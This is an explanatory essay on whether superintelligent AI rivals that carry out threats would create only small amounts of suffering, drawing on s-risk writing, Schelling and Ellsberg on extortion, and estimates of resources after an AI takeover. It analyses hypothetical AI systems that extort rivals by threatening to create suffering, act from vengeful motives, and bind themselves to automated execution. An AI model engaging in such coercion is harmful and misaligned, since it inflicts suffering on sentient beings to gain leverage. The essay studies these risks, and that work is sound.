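# Resource limits on the scale of executed threats between superintelligent rivals

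## What is the claim that executed threats would stay small?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of reasoning and planning. Several might exist at once with conflicting goals, and each might control more matter, energy and computing power than any state has ever had. They could fight, trade or divide the available resources. One could also threaten to bring about something another hates unless the other makes a concession, and it may carry out the threat if the other refuses. If the refusing system cares about the welfare of sentient beings, carrying out the threat may mean deliberately creating suffering.

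According to one sceptical argument, an executed threat would create little suffering by cosmic standards. Creating suffering uses resources that the threatening system could spend on its own goals, so it would devote only a small fraction of them to carrying out the threat. This argument is about the size of an executed threat, which is a separate question from how often rivals would carry out threats.

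### Suffering on a cosmic scale

Researchers call the outcomes at issue suffering risks, or s-risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined the term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from a research organisation that works mainly on such risks. S-risks, in their definition, are risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, leaving aside whatever nobody can influence. (Others compare with all the suffering on Earth so far, which is usually a much lower bar.)

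S-risks overlap with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is hardly an existential catastrophe. In a future with 10^35 happy individuals, some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones, about one in ten billion of the population. The event takes away almost none of the future's potential.

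Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides risks of suffering on this scale into three kinds. Incidental s-risks are unintended consequences of some large project, natural ones come about without any agent's intervention, and agential ones involve intelligent beings inflicting harm intentionally. Executed threats are agential. An agent might inflict harm out of malice or a wish for revenge, but a party that makes threats usually has no interest in suffering itself and creates it to serve some other goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a situation where this becomes possible, in which an uncompassionate faction tries to extort a compassionate rival by threatening to bring about bad states of affairs. The threat gives the first faction leverage because its rival is compassionate.

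### The order of play

The coercer is the party that makes a threat, and the target is the party it threatens. The coercer moves first, stating a demand and declaring a policy of harming the target unless the target complies. If the target gives in, the coercer gets what it demanded and, provided it keeps its word, does no harm. If the target refuses, the coercer can either drop the matter or carry out the harm it announced. The suffering at issue occurs only if the coercer executes the threat after a refusal.

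Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give a small-scale example in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can therefore commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whichever he chooses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. This makes her threat extortion, meaning a threat that leaves the target worse off than if the coercer had never approached it, whether or not the target gives in. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) acknowledges that the ability to make threats can be desirable as a deterrent to socially harmful behaviour.

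The coercer would most like the target to give in. If the target refuses, a coercer that considers only the choice it then faces would rather drop the matter than spend resources on carrying out the threat. The target has every reason to work this out in advance, so the threat moves it only as far as it believes the coercer would follow through anyway.

### Where the doubt comes from

People who see few plausible routes to s-risks tend to treat conflict as the exception. In a 2017 online discussion of s-risks, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), said that most of the proposed scenarios seemed unlikely to lead to optimised suffering, which is suffering that a system deliberately arranges resources to produce. Conflict was the only named route that made sense to him. He guessed, without giving a calculation,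 that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than existential risks, and that the available ways of working directly against them were perhaps ten times less effective. He also held that almost all s-risks come about because some civilisations hate suffering, which bears on what a coercer would choose to spend resources on. His two figures concern probability and tractability, not the size of an executed threat, so someone could accept both and still think the rare case would be enormous.

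A commenter in another online exchange came closer to the sceptical answer, arguing that suffering wastes energy for any goal except suffering itself, so any s-risk from advanced AI would be momentary. The commenter gave the example of growing meat from single cells, which would involve no suffering and would presumably be more efficient than raising animals. In the same way, an advanced system would stop making anyone suffer once it had worked out how to get what it wants without the waste. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a related argument. It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them, whereas technologically mature AI systems would have no instrumental use for humanity's future, and so no instrumental reason to create bad conditions for it as a side effect.

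Both arguments are about suffering as a by-product, where they have some force, but they apply poorly to threats. As long as suffering is what the target most wants to avoid, a coercer cannot remove it from the threat without losing some of its leverage. The prospect of suffering is useful to the coercer until the target refuses, but inflicting it afterwards does look like the waste of energy the commenter had in mind.

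No named author seems to have published a worked-out argument for the sceptical answer. It appears mainly in comments, and the numbered steps in the next part are a reconstruction of it. This may be because there is little public writing on threats in general. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe it as very limited and say that people hesitate to spread their research because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely. Their own discussion comes closest to addressing how much a given fraction of resources would matter, and it supports the opposite of the sceptical answer. On many moral views, bad things matter more than good ones, and if one of those views is right, executed threats could remove most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that they have not examined the issue in depth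 themselves.

### The argument in five steps

A party's endowment is all the matter, energy and computing power that it controls or will control. The share is the fraction of its endowment that the coercer uses to execute the threat.

1. Execution costs resources, which the coercer could have put to its own goals.
2. Once the target has refused, execution wins nothing back. The demand stays unmet whether or not the coercer inflicts the harm.
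3. A rational coercer therefore keeps the share small.
4. The suffering that execution creates grows with the resources spent on it.
5. So the suffering from an executed threat stays far below astronomical scale.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a post about redirecting threats towards something harmless, also holds that executing a threat leaves the coercer worse off, but adds that the coercer may know by how much while the target does not. Such a target cannot safely infer from step 1 that the coercer will use few resources.

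Step 2 assumes a single encounter with no onlookers. It also assumes that the coercer cares about the harm only as a means of getting compliance. DiGiovanni mentions AI systems with vengeful motives, which might arise from selection pressures similar to those that made humans vengeful. Such a system would get something it wants from carrying out the threat even after a refusal, so step 2 would be false of it and the sceptical argument would not apply.

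Steps 1 and 2 support a stronger conclusion than step 3, which is a problem for the argument. If carrying out a threat uses resources and wins nothing, a coercer that simply weighs resources against gains after the refusal will spend nothing at all. But a target that knows this has no reason to give in, so the coercer has little reason to make the threat. A coercer that does execute a threat must therefore have some further reason. It may have made a commitment that makes it act as announced even when it would later prefer not to, or it may want its next target to believe it. This further reason also helps determine how much the coercer spends, so a sceptic who says "small" rather than "zero" needs to explain why it would justify a small outlay and not a large one. The online remarks don't explain this. An explanation may still be possible, since demonstrations that use few resources are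 sometimes enough to keep up a reputation, but it would have to come from the theory of commitments and reputations, not just from the observation that suffering is wasteful.

### What the argument limits

Suppose step 3 is right anyway. The move from there to step 5 needs more than step 4, as one can see by writing out what the total depends on:

suffering = endowment × share × suffering per unit of resource × duration

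The third factor is the amount of suffering that one unit of resource sustains in a year, and the fourth is the number of years the coercer continues. "Resource" here means capacity in use, such as running hardware and its power supply. If it instead meant the total energy used over all time, the share would already include duration. The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it is useful for showing which factor a given consideration affects.

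Steps 1 to 3 concern only the share of its resources that a coercer spends on executing threats, not the other factors that determine how much suffering results. Suppose two coercers produce suffering at the same rate per unit of resource and for equally long. The first spends a tenth of its endowment on execution. The second has an endowment a trillion times larger and spends a millionth of it. The second spends a far smaller share but creates ten million times as much suffering. "Small" in step 3 means small relative to the coercer's endowment, so step 3 can hold even when the total amount of suffering is far larger than step 5 claims.

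The argument doesn't limit the size of the endowment, and there are reasons to expect a very large one. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay treats space colonisation as an attractive subgoal for almost any powerful optimising system, because it gives control over the most resources. Althaus and Gloor infer that the harm would be enormous even if only a small portion of those resources went to purposes that involve suffering. They were thinking mainly of suffering as a by-product, but a small share of a very large endowment would also be a large amount if it were used to carry out threats.

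The third factor, harm per unit of resource, is a bigger problem for the sceptic, because the incentive to save resources that keeps the share low also tends to raise this factor. A coercer that wants to threaten a given amount of harm with as few resources as possible will look for ways to get more harm out of each unit. A low share may therefore mean that the coercer has become more efficient, while the total harm is unchanged.

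A sceptic could most naturally extend the argument to duration. If carrying out a threat keeps using resources and wins nothing back, the coercer has a reason to stop at every moment, including the first. The commenter who expected s-risks to be momentary reasoned along these lines, though about by-products rather than executed threats. The extension also requires that the coercer stay free to reconsider after it has begun. A coercer that bound itself in advance to carrying out a threat for a long time may have given up that freedom, and the five steps do not rule this out.

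One reply to the sceptical argument is that coercers size their threats to the stakes, so a rival playing for a large part of the universe would have reason to threaten on the same scale. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, allows that a coercer might want to make its threat as big as possible to force the target to give in. A second reply is that automation makes execution easy, because a coercer can hand the task to machinery before the target answers and need not decide again afterwards. This is more tempting because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. A third reply is that commitments escalate, with each side binding itself to outdo the other's latest move, until a threat that began with a tiny share of the coercer's endowment claims a large one.

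## How small a share would keep the suffering below astronomical scale?

"Astronomical" has two senses in writing on s-risks, and the sceptical argument is much stronger under one than the other. In the absolute sense, suffering is astronomical if it far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. In the relative sense, it must be significant compared with everything else the future contains.

People can talk past each other when they don't say whether they define s-risks by the absolute amount of suffering or by the proportion of resources devoted to it. In one online exchange, a participant saw few plausible paths to s-risks because an amoral AI system would have little use for human suffering. A commenter replied that this was probably false on the absolute definition. If an intergalactic civilisation used just 0.01% of its resources to run programs that contain suffering, such as simulations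 of nature or very realistic video games, the total would vastly exceed all past suffering on Earth. The commenter would have agreed if s-risks meant futures that devote a large proportion of computation to suffering, and the participant said that was roughly what they had in mind. In the commenter's examples the suffering is a by-product, but the same arithmetic applies to an executed threat.

Althaus and Gloor's definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay is relative in a different way, because it leaves out the good things. They give an example of an s-risk that is hardly an existential catastrophe. Only someone who gives one unhappy life more weight than ten billion happy ones would think the suffering in it outweighs the happiness. Below, "relative" means relative to everything else, including the good things.

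### One trillionth of a star

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose a coercer controls one star like the Sun, captures all its output, and can run a human-like mind on a computer with as much power as a brain needs. It spends one trillionth of the output on execution:

3.8 × 10^26 W × 10^-12 = 3.8 × 10^14 W

3.8 × 10^14 W ÷ 20 W per mind = 1.9 × 10^13 minds

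That is nineteen trillion minds running at once, or about 160 for every human ever born, going by the usual estimate of 117 billion.

A head count leaves out time, however. If each of those 117 billion people had lived for 70 years, far longer than the average for most of history, humanity would have lived about 8.2 trillion years in total. Nineteen trillion minds would live that many years in just over five months. They would probably match humanity's total suffering even sooner, because minds created to carry out a threat might suffer constantly, while most humans do not.

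The whole star could run 1.9 × 10^25 minds. If execution lasts a year, the coercer exceeds the human total of 8.2 trillion mind-years once its share is above about 4 × 10^-13. The limit is about 4 × 10^-15 for a century and about 4 × 10^-19 for a million years. These limits mark where the suffering would match past human suffering, and "far exceeding" it would take more. If "far exceeding" means a thousand times as much, each limit rises a thousandfold, and a coercer that continued for a century would still have to keep its share below about 4 × 10^-12.

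### Changing the inputs

The table shows how long one trillionth of the coercer's endowment would take to match the past total under different assumptions.

| Endowment | Past total to match | Power needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sun-like star | All human lives, at 70 years each | 20 W per mind | 5 months |
| One Sun-like star | All human lives, at 70 years each | 2,000 W per mind | 43 years |
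| One Sun-like star | All human lives, at 70 years each | 0.2 W per mind | Under 2 days |
| One Sun-like star | All animals | As much suffering per watt as in a nervous system | 1.3 million years |
| 100 billion Sun-like stars | All animals | As much suffering per watt as in a nervous system | 7 minutes |

Including wild animals makes far more difference than changing the energy per mind by a factor of a hundred. Nobody knows how many animals have lived or which of them could suffer, so the comparison here uses energy instead. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), an essay on what future technology could do with a given amount of energy, gives no figures for this comparison, stating only that the Sun puts out orders of magnitude more energy than goes into life on Earth, let alone into animal nervous systems. Plants and other photosynthesising organisms store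 energy at a rate of roughly 10^14 watts, and the table assumes that 1% of this has powered animal nervous systems for the past 500 million years. One trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 times that 1%, so it would take about 1.3 million years to supply the same total energy.

The sceptic could therefore be right about step 5 even in the absolute sense. If animals count, and the coercer has one star and carries out the threat for only a few thousand years, a share of one trillionth causes less suffering than evolution already has.

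The case disappears once the coercer has a galaxy. (Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so for a real galaxy the seven minutes might be half an hour.) Writers on AI takeover often assume even more resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on how many people would die if AI systems seized power, guesses that preserving Earth would take less than one billionth of the resources those systems will eventually reach. Keeping humans alive only as uploads, which are software copies of their brains, might take about one trillionth. The essay suggests that an AI with extremely little concern for humans might give up either amount. A commenter objects that one billionth of the total might still be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and the essay's author agrees that this is a very large amount in absolute terms. On the commenter's figures, one trillionth of the total is a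 hundred million stars. If they were all like the Sun, they could power about 2 × 10^33 human-like minds.

### What the star calculation takes for granted

The calculation depends mainly on whether digital minds can suffer. They might, according to some theories of consciousness, but DiGiovanni acknowledges that this is philosophically controversial. If they can't, nineteen trillion programs contain no suffering, and only living creatures count. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or something like 10,000 watts of sunlight if crops turn 1% of it into food. One trillionth of the star's output would then feed about 38 billion people, who would take around two centuries to match the human total, not counting the resources needed for land and shelter. If digital minds can't suffer, the sceptic's position is therefore much stronger for a coercer with one star, though a coercer with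 many galaxies could still pass the absolute threshold with a small share.

The 20-watt figure assumes that computers will be about as efficient as brains. Shulman expects that very efficient hardware could run emulations of animal nervous systems on much less energy, and that one could streamline the programs further. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggests that an advanced AI might run quite simple algorithms at massive scale, and that these may be similar enough to the pain processes in our brains to matter. If so, each watt could sustain many more sufferers than the calculation assumes, although each might count for less.

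The calculation counts every run of a program in full, even when the runs are identical. Someone who thinks that an identical second run adds no suffering would count only the distinct minds. The total could then be far smaller, because running one program a trillion times is presumably easier than designing a trillion different minds.

### When suffering outweighs the rest

For the relative sense, let *s* be the fraction of all the future's resources that goes into executed threats, and suppose that everything else goes into good things. A unit of resources spent on good things adds 1 to the value of the future, and a unit spent on suffering subtracts *w*. Then

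value = (1 − *s*) − *ws* = 1 − (1 + *w*)*s*

and the future is net negative once *s* exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). If suffering and good things count equally per unit of resources (*w* = 1), executed threats would have to take up more than 50% of everything. For *w* = 99 the threshold is 1%, and for *w* = 999,999 it is one millionth.

A future can lose most of its value well before that. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. If nothing else goes wrong, a future falls below that line when the share going to executed threats exceeds half the threshold (25% for *w* = 1 and 0.5% for *w* = 99).

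This is much more favourable to the sceptic. One trillionth of a star's output could sustain 160 suffering minds for every human ever born, but their suffering would offset little of the value of everything else the star could power unless *w* were somewhere near a trillion. Even the online commenter's 0.01% share makes the future net negative only if *w* exceeds 9,999.

In a footnote to the PDF edition of Forethought's series, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a case where executed threats use 1% of all resources. If bads weigh the same as goods, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, even if the threats are of the worst kind. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is certainly negative, though the formula puts it only just below zero, at minus 1% of what it could have been. Another footnote gives MacAskill's own estimate, from draft work on moral uncertainty, that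 bads like suffering should get around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If suffering and happiness also take the same resources to produce, the share at which the future's value falls to zero is 20% for a weight of 4 and about 9% for a weight of 10. A 1% share then lowers the future's value by 5 to 11 percentage points, which is a large loss but leaves most of the value in place.

The formula treats everyone's resources, including the coercer's, as one pool. A coercer that controls a tenth of the pool would have to spend 10% of its own resources to reach a threshold of 1%. But whatever it doesn't spend on execution goes to its own goals, which may be worth nothing to anyone else, and that would lower the threshold. If only a fraction *g* of all resources goes into good things, the future is net negative once *s* exceeds *g*/*w*. For example, if the coercer and the target each control half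 the pool and only the target's half produces anything good, then with *w* = 99 the threshold falls from 1% of all resources to about 0.5%, which is about 1% of the coercer's own.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt very optimistic forecasts. Althaus and Gloor report in a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that some notable effective altruists privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to future suffering at a million to one. They think this is far too high. If producing suffering takes as many resources as producing the same amount of happiness, anyone who accepts the estimate must also expect executed threats to use at most about one millionth of the resources spent on happiness, even if threats are the only source of suffering.

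For some people, no share is small enough. DiGiovanni describes views that give intense suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of good can make up for it. No finite *w* represents such a view, so the relative sense doesn't help the sceptic here.

### How different moral views count a small share

So far we have assumed that each extra unit of good or bad counts as much as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider moral views that reject this assumption, and ask how good the future would be on those views if executed threats took up a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

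On some of these views, the value of good things has a ceiling, so a civilisation that already has enough of them gains almost nothing from more. How much an executed threat lowers total value then depends on whether one subtracts the bad things from the good before applying the ceiling, or values the two separately.

Suppose one subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling on value. A civilisation spread over many galaxies may have far more good things than it needs to reach the ceiling, so a little suffering only reduces the surplus. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is likely on this kind of view, provided bads don't weigh very heavily. If they do, executed threats reduce the net value enough to make a mostly-great future unlikely.

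If one values goods and bads separately, the surplus doesn't offset the bads. Suppose a civilisation has a billion galaxies and needs only one of them to reach the ceiling for good things. Suppose also that the value of bad things has a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, and that one galaxy's worth of suffering reaches it. A share of one billionth then cancels everything good in the other galaxies, and the future is worth nothing on balance. With a much deeper floor, or none at all, it would probably be worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore judge a mostly-great future unlikely on any view of this kind.

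The separate views are a particular problem for the sceptic because, on these views, how bad the future is depends on the absolute amount of suffering, so pointing to its tiny share no longer helps. These views are not obviously eccentric. According to DiGiovanni, many people think that adding happy lives matters less and less as their number grows, while adding a miserable life to a miserable population is just as bad however large that population is.

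On the remaining views, which have no ceiling, Moorhouse and MacAskill again think that executed threats make a mostly-great future unlikely if bads weigh heavily. If bads don't weigh heavily, a small share does little damage, as in the case where 1% of resources removes two points. They are still unsure whether the future would be mostly great, but here because people who each want as much as possible of different things find it hard to share the same resources. If it were possible to prevent threats altogether, these would be the only views on which trade and compromise still failed to produce a mostly-great future.

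Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most of the views they considered are sensitive to executed threats, and that trying hard to prevent such threats is worthwhile even if it requires some sacrifice. They don't say how small a "small but meaningful" fraction might be. A sceptic who expects shares of around one trillionth could accept nearly all of this analysis and reply that such a share isn't meaningful. That reply works for views that subtract bads from goods first and for views with no ceiling, unless *w* is enormous, but it fails for views that value goods and bads separately if the endowment is large enough.

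### Is suffering cheaper to produce than happiness?

The number *w* depends on both how much suffering a unit of resources yields compared with happiness and how much a unit of suffering matters compared with a unit of happiness. MacAskill's 4 to 10 is an estimate of the second. If a unit of resources also yielded ten times as much suffering as happiness, *w* would be between 40 and 100, and the threshold would fall to between about 2.4% and 1%.

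Shulman imagines computing hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and hardware built to do the same for pain, which he calls dolorium. By default, he expects a joule to yield as much pain in dolorium as pleasure in hedonium. Pleasure and pain involve similar connections to memory, reflection and decision-making, so he sees no reason for one to need more energy.

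People tend to find the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and Shulman thinks evolution explains this. An animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single act of sex, so pain has had to be the stronger signal. Hedonium and dolorium don't have to guide an animal's behavior, so nothing similar would limit the intensity of hedonium's pleasure.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that pain might be easier to create than pleasure, just as far more physical states are deadly than healthy. The reader said that stimulating some nerves is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolution had tied pain to damage, which is easy to detect at a particular spot in the body, and that artificial minds need not work this way. The reader then pointed out that some minds want the outside world to be a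 certain way. If they have accurate information, satisfying them requires actually changing the world, which could take far more resources than producing a feeling.

This last objection came up again in the 2017 discussion of s-risks. One participant thought that an s-risk could be over a million times worse than extinction, partly because pain is only an internal state while much of what humans value lies outside their heads. Another replied that good things might be more complicated to design without needing much more matter or energy. That seems right, since a complicated design has to be worked out only once, but the reply doesn't address values that require large amounts of real matter to be in a certain state.

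Christiano replied that future minds, including very human-like ones, might differ from present humans in ways that let good experiences be produced with far fewer resources. He guessed that there was a good chance, say over 25%, that good things could be as efficient as bad ones. He also warned against averaging over extreme ratios. If *w* is equally likely to be 1 or about two million, its average is about a million, which suggests a threshold of one millionth. But one could just as well hold the badness of suffering fixed and average the value of good things relative to it. That value is either 1 or almost nothing, so its average is about one half, which is equivalent to a *w* of 2 and gives a threshold of one third. The same uncertainty gives thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 300,000, depending on which side one holds fixed. Some chance of an enormous *w* is therefore not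 enough to show that even a millionth would be too much.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that it makes sense to compare the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain, because nobody has said what one unit of either is. He likens the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could define a unit as the smallest difference that a subject can notice, but hardware built to maximise such differences might not seem to suffer especially severely. He adds that Shulman's comparison covers only running the hardware. Building it and writing the software might still take fewer resources for pain than for pleasure. This would probably matter little to a coercer that executes a threat on a large scale and for a long time, because running the hardware would use most of the resources.

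Showing that happiness and suffering take equal energy to produce would not settle the moral weight either. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding argues that Shulman assumes the symmetry without justifying it. Even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst suffering, he says, it would not follow that one could make up for the other. He thinks a lack of happiness is not a problem if nobody exists who needs it, whereas suffering is urgent for whoever undergoes it. On his view, *w* would be very large or have no finite value, however much happiness or suffering a joule can produce.

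Even if Shulman is right about energy, his symmetry is between the most efficient suffering and the most efficient happiness, and a real future may contain only one of them. People who care about friendship, knowledge or beauty may not want hedonium at all. Shulman himself thinks that, on a hedonistic count, ordinary human and animal life would be negligible next to hedonium or dolorium. If the target fills its galaxies with flourishing but ordinary lives, and the coercer uses something close to dolorium, *w* could be many orders of magnitude above 1 on that count, and a correspondingly tiny share could outweigh everything good.

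This gap would be smaller in a future where powerful groups want hedonium and make a lot of it. But a commenter on Shulman's essay argued that rivals could most credibly threaten to make dolorium in such futures, because a powerful party would care about it. The commenter expected little hedonium or dolorium in futures where the powerful want only to survive and spread.

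## How large a threat would a rational coercer make?

Baumann gives a small example of extortion in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and every dollar is worth the same to them. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has, at a cost of $500 to herself. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, they both keep their $10,000.

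Baumann works out three ratios from these outcomes and suggests how high or low each has to be for extortion to work well. (He names only the threat ratio.)

| Ratio | Alice and Bob | Extortion works well if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain ratio: what Alice gains if Bob pays, divided by what she loses if she presses the button | $1,000 ÷ $500 = 2 | Above 1 |
| Compliance ratio: what Bob loses by paying, divided by the further loss if he refuses and she presses the button | $1,000 ÷ $9,000 = 0.11 | Below 1 |
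| Threat ratio: the harm to Bob, divided by the cost to Alice | $10,000 ÷ $500 = 20 | Above 1 |

The cut-offs are heuristics, and he gives an example of each one failing. If the button cost Alice $5,000 to press, the gain ratio would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, the compliance ratio would rise to 9, and Bob would lose almost as much by paying as by refusing. If the button also destroyed all of Alice's money, the threat ratio would be 1, and Bob would have little reason to believe she would press it.

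Alice's button does a fixed amount of harm, whereas a superintelligent coercer could choose how much to threaten. Baumann leaves open how much it would choose. A bigger threat lowers the compliance ratio, which helps Alice, but it also takes more resources to carry out, which lowers the gain ratio. The threat ratio stays the same. Because of this trade-off, he guesses that Alice wouldn't necessarily make her threat arbitrarily big, but he would like a better formal account. His *Research priorities for preventing threats* also lists the question as one that researchers should work on.

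His cut-offs imply a rough range for how much a coercer should be ready to spend on executing a threat. Suppose Alice can spend any amount, and each dollar does $20 of harm. Suppose also that the harm is something Bob would pay to avoid, so it can exceed the $10,000 he owns. If she demands $1,000, the gain ratio is above 1 only if execution costs her less than $1,000. The compliance ratio is below 1 only if the harm is more than twice the demand, or $2,000, which requires her to spend more than $100. She should therefore be ready to spend between a tenth of her demand and all of it.

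Both limits are proportional to the demand. If a coercer with the same threat ratio demanded a galaxy, it would have to be ready to spend at least a tenth of a galaxy. For a coercer with a billion galaxies, that would be only one ten-billionth of its endowment. But if two rivals have equal endowments and one demands half of the other's, the lower limit is 5% of the coercer's endowment.

### How likely execution has to be

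Bob may have reason to give in even if he doubts that Alice would carry out her threat. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied threats at the RAND Corporation, asked how likely it has to be that a threat will be carried out before the target should give in. He called this probability the critical risk.

Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* illustrates the victim's choice with a robbery Ellsberg described in a lecture. A woman handed a bank teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face, and he gave her $3,420. Suppose the teller loses 20 units of utility if he complies. If he refuses, he loses 100 if she throws the acid and nothing if she doesn't. If she would throw it with probability *p*, he loses 100*p* on average by refusing, so he should comply once *p* is above 20/100, or one in five.

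Bob's critical risk is $1,000/$10,000, or 10%. In general it is the demand divided by the harm. If *d* is the demand, *x* is what the coercer would spend on execution and *t* is the threat ratio, then

critical risk = *d* ÷ (*tx*)

The critical risk falls as *x* grows, so a coercer whose threats are hard to believe can compensate by threatening more harm. If Bob thinks there is only a 1% chance that Alice would follow through, she has to threaten more than $100,000 of harm to get her $1,000. At a threat ratio of 20, she must be ready to spend over $5,000, more than half of what she owns.

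A larger threat helps Alice only if it remains believable. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, noted that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. If a threat ten times as large is a tenth as believable, Bob's expected loss from refusing stays the same and Alice gains nothing.

Ellsberg's work on nuclear war suggests another reason to threaten more than the minimum. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) applied the critical risk to a Soviet first strike, where it was the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He argued that deterrence is more reliable the worse striking looks compared with waiting. A wide margin makes it less dangerous if American estimates of Soviet payoffs are badly wrong, if the payoffs change,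 or if somebody acts on impulse or without authority.

A coercer that isn't sure how much its target hates the threatened harm has a similar reason to leave a margin. The analogy is limited because Ellsberg was concerned with preventing an attack, not extracting resources, and he considered his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

### The smallest threat that works

The economist Thomas Schelling makes the best case for small threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He starts from a difference between threats and promises. Someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess when the promise succeeds. A threat has to be carried out only if it fails, so someone who threatens more than necessary usually loses nothing extra, because the other side gives in.

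So far this counts against the sceptic, because an excessive threat uses no resources if it works. Schelling mentions one exception. If the coercer has to buy and display the means of carrying out the threat, it will prefer the cheaper option, and tear gas may cost more or less than a grenade. But for many threats, he says, the greatest drawback is the risk of having to carry them out.

This risk is what makes moderation worthwhile. Suppose the coercer threatens to inflict a fraction π of the largest harm it can do. Set the target's payoff at 0 if it yields, 1 if it refuses and suffers no harm, and −*X* if it refuses and suffers the full harm. It prefers to yield if

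(1 − π) − π*X* < 0, or π > 1/(1 + *X*)

Now suppose that the threat fails with a fixed probability *P*, whatever its size. The message might not arrive, for example, or the target might be one of the few that no threat can move. Set the coercer's payoff at 1 if the target yields, 0 if nothing happens and −*Y* if it inflicts the full harm. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *P*) − *P*π*Y*

This falls as π grows, so the coercer should choose the smallest π that works.

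In Alice's case, *X* is 9, because pressing the button would cost Bob nine times as much as he gains by keeping his $1,000. She should therefore make her threat about a tenth as big as the button allows, spending just over $50 to execute it and doing just over $1,000 of harm. Such a threat can be worth making even if it usually fails. If 95% of people in Bob's position refused, she would gain $1,000 one time in twenty and lose about $50 the other nineteen times, making a small profit on average. In general, a threat of the minimum size is profitable if the odds of failure are below *t* to 1.

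The smallest threat that can work depends on the stakes, because the harm must be at least as bad for the target as giving in. A coercer that demands a galaxy, for example, has to threaten something that the target would find at least as bad as losing a galaxy.

A high threat ratio lets the coercer commit fewer resources to a threat without making it any less bad for the target. Suppose the target thinks that a unit of resources spent on suffering does a trillion times as much harm as a unit spent on its own goals does good. The coercer could then demand a galaxy while committing only a trillionth of one. If the target refused and the coercer carried out the threat, the target would think that the suffering cancelled out everything good it could do with a galaxy. Anyone who shared the target's values would therefore consider the threat large in the relative sense, despite the tiny share of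 resources it used.

Schelling calls the fixed probability of failure "a somewhat special assumption". He compares it to dividing burglars into people who steal for money, who are deterred by the threat of punishment, and people who steal for fun, who aren't. Threatening more punishment than it takes to deter the first group then deters no one else. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how much they mind punishment, each increase deters a few more, so a coercer facing such a range of targets has a reason to threaten more than the minimum. A fixed probability is more plausible when threats fail because communication breaks down.

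Another reason he gives for moderation is that a threat can be carried out by accident. A robber's gun may fire before the victim has time to comply, and a watchdog may bite invited guests. If a bigger threat carries a proportionally bigger risk of such accidents, the coercer again does best with the smallest threat that works.

### A small threat or a small chance of a large one

In Schelling's calculation, π can be either the size of the harm or the probability that the coercer inflicts all of it. Someone who has only a grenade but would rather have tear gas can threaten a mere chance of setting it off. Both ways of reducing the threat have the same expected loss in his model.

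Reducing the threatened harm and reducing its probability lead to very different executed threats, however. After a refusal, a coercer that cut the harm to a tenth will inflict that tenth, while one that threatened a one-in-ten chance of the full harm will usually inflict nothing and occasionally inflict all of it. Schelling's argument for small threats therefore limits the size of an executed threat only if the coercer reduces the harm, not just its probability.

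Schelling was particularly interested in threats that leave something to chance. Someone who says only that they may carry out a threat is normally admitting that they haven't committed themselves, unless the outcome is partly outside their control. If a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, for example, the driver can speed up until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to convince the hitchhiker that he would crash deliberately, because driving fast is dangerous whatever he intends.

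In the same way, Schelling thought that a limited war deters partly by creating a risk of all-out war that nobody would choose. If a government creates a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and its opponent goes ahead anyway, both will probably escape it, but the low probability would not make the war any smaller if it happened.

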